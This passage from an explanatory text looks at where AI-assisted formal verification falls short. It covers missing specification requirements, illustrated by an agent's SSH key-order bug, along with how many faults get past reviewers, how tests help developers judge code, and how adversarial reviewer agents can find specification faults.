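Automatic tests that use deliberately wrong outputs, like those in SpecRL, found this gap. Across the whole collection, they found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

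A missing requirement may be especially hard to notice because there is no wrong line to read. In Philipp's SPARK project, an agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two of the values from which the program computes its encryption keys. No contract specified their order, so GNATprove accepted the code. The program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, since that exchange does not use the resulting keys. The fault appeared only when the two exchanged their first encrypted packet.

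Even fairly good review leaves a noticeable share of errors. Wang and colleagues examined verified contracts from older models and found confirmed faults in about a quarter of them. At that rate, if a reviewer caught 80% of the faulty contracts and never rejected a good one, about 6% of the approved contracts would still be faulty. If the reviewer caught half, about 14% would be.

Concrete examples may be easier to judge than formulas. In a study of TiCoder, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time when they could approve or reject tests, compared with 40% when they could not. They also reported less mental effort when they had the tests. The study measured judgements of code, so it does not show how often developers would notice a fault in a formal contract.

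Other AI agents can take over part of the search for faults. In the zero-trust project, separate agents reviewed the formal description of a language that Verus uses internally, and they had to support their objections with concrete counterexamples. The description failed four of six reviews, although each time it had passed all of the first agents' own tests. One reviewer found that two programs read a specially chosen name differently, which allowed a false proof to pass both. But almost all the agents ran the same model, so they could misread what the human supervisor wanted in the same way.
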